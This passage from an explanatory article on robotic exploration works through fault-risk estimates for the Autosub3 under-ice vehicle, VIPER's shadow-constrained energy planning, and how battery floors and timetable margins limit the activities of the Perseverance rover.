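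Before sending its successor, Autosub3, under an Antarctic glacier in 2009, the team estimated the risk from the vehicle's record of faults. Experts judged how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss if it had occurred under ice. These judgements can be combined into a probability of surviving a dive of length $d$:

$$S(d) = \prod_{i:\,d_i \le d}\left(1-\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance at which fault $i$ occurred, $p_i$ is the judged probability that it would have caused a loss, and $n_i$ is the number of past dives that got at least that far.

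Suppose a vehicle has had two relevant faults. One occurred after 5 km, a distance that 20 dives had reached, and would have caused a loss under ice with probability 0.5. The other occurred after 15 km, which only ten dives had reached, and would have caused a loss with probability 0.2. The probability of surviving a 20 km dive is then $0.975 \times 0.98 = 0.956$, so the risk of loss is about 4.5 percent. The risk over six such dives is about 24 percent.

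The team can reduce this risk by running the vehicle in open water first. If the vehicle covers 10 km there and then 20 km under the ice, a fault at 5 km occurs where the ship can still recover the vehicle. If the record contains no other faults within 30 km, the risk under the ice falls to 2 percent. But the test run uses a third of the journey's energy, which the vehicle could otherwise have spent exploring.

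People use this estimate to decide whether to launch, but it doesn't give the vehicle a rule for deciding whether to go further once it is under the ice. It also depends on expert opinion and a short history, and old faults may not predict new ones after a repair or a change of components. Autosub3 completed six missions and travelled about 500 km beneath the glacier, but six returns are too few to tell whether the risk per dive was low or moderate. Even with a 10 percent risk on each dive, a vehicle would survive all six more than half the time.

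### A lunar rover waiting to launch

VIPER, a solar-powered rover, will be NASA's next test of exploration on a tight energy supply. It will look for water in permanently shadowed craters near the Moon's south pole, and NASA expects it to drive more than 30 km. In 2024, Lamarre and colleagues expected the mission in late 2024 or early 2025, but Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 lander is now due to deliver the rover in 2027 (Xinhua, *NASA advances lunar rover development for future Moon Base*, 2026).

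Moving shadows limit VIPER's route, as they did in the lunar simulations. The rover has to return to sunlight often enough to recharge, and it has to stay within reach of a safe haven. Lamarre and colleagues point out that a fault that would be harmless in sunlight can be fatal in shadow if it delays the rover past its next chance to charge.

They illustrate this with a rover that has a fault partway through a tour of several sites. A planner that ignores another possible fault finds a new route that still includes the fourth site. A second fault in shadow then makes the rover miss a crucial charging period, and it runs out of energy. A planner that allows for further faults skips the fourth site and leaves the shadow early.

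People will make most of these decisions for VIPER. A radio signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon, so drivers on Earth can direct the rover and respond quickly to problems. The rover will measure temperature, lighting and terrain, which could improve the energy forecasts for later missions. Until VIPER lands, the evidence for its energy plan comes from maps, models and tests on Earth.

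### What the margins cost

Perseverance's 40 percent floor and the extra time in its old timetables are both margins, but they affect exploration differently. The generator produces energy whether the battery is at 45 percent or 90 percent, so a rover that keeps 1,000 Wh untouched can still use nearly all the energy it produces over a month. The floor mainly limits how much the rover can do in one long stretch. It also makes waste more likely, because a battery that starts the night at 40 percent fills up sooner than one that starts at 20 percent.

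Extra time in the timetable uses energy every sol because the rover stays awake through it. A planner that can move activities needs less extra time. Suppose a day contains ten activities with independent, normally distributed durations, each averaging 45 minutes with a standard deviation of 7.5 minutes. A fixed timetable that allows 60 minutes for each includes 150 minutes of margin, yet there is still about a 21 percent chance that at least one activity will overrun its slot.

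If each activity can start as soon as the previous one ends, the rover needs only enough time for all ten together. The standard deviation of the total is $7.5\sqrt{10} = 23.7$ minutes, so a shared margin of 47 minutes leaves a 2.3 percent chance of overrunning. This cuts the margin by more than two-thirds and makes the day's plan more reliable. The saving disappears if the durations all rise and fall together, as they might when an unusually cold day makes all the heating take longer. The shared margin would then have to be 150 minutes to give the same protection.

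The results from Mars suggest that the mission's forecasts still leave a lot of energy spare. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that operators leave optional activities out of the power forecast they make on Earth, and that these activities tend to run even when that forecast shows too little energy for them. If 96 percent of optional activities run, the operators could probably list more. Some of the additions would not fit, but the rover loses little by skipping an optional observation, because the planner checks the forecast charge before adding one. The 7.7 percent gain is therefore probably smaller than the amount of exploration lost to the old margins.
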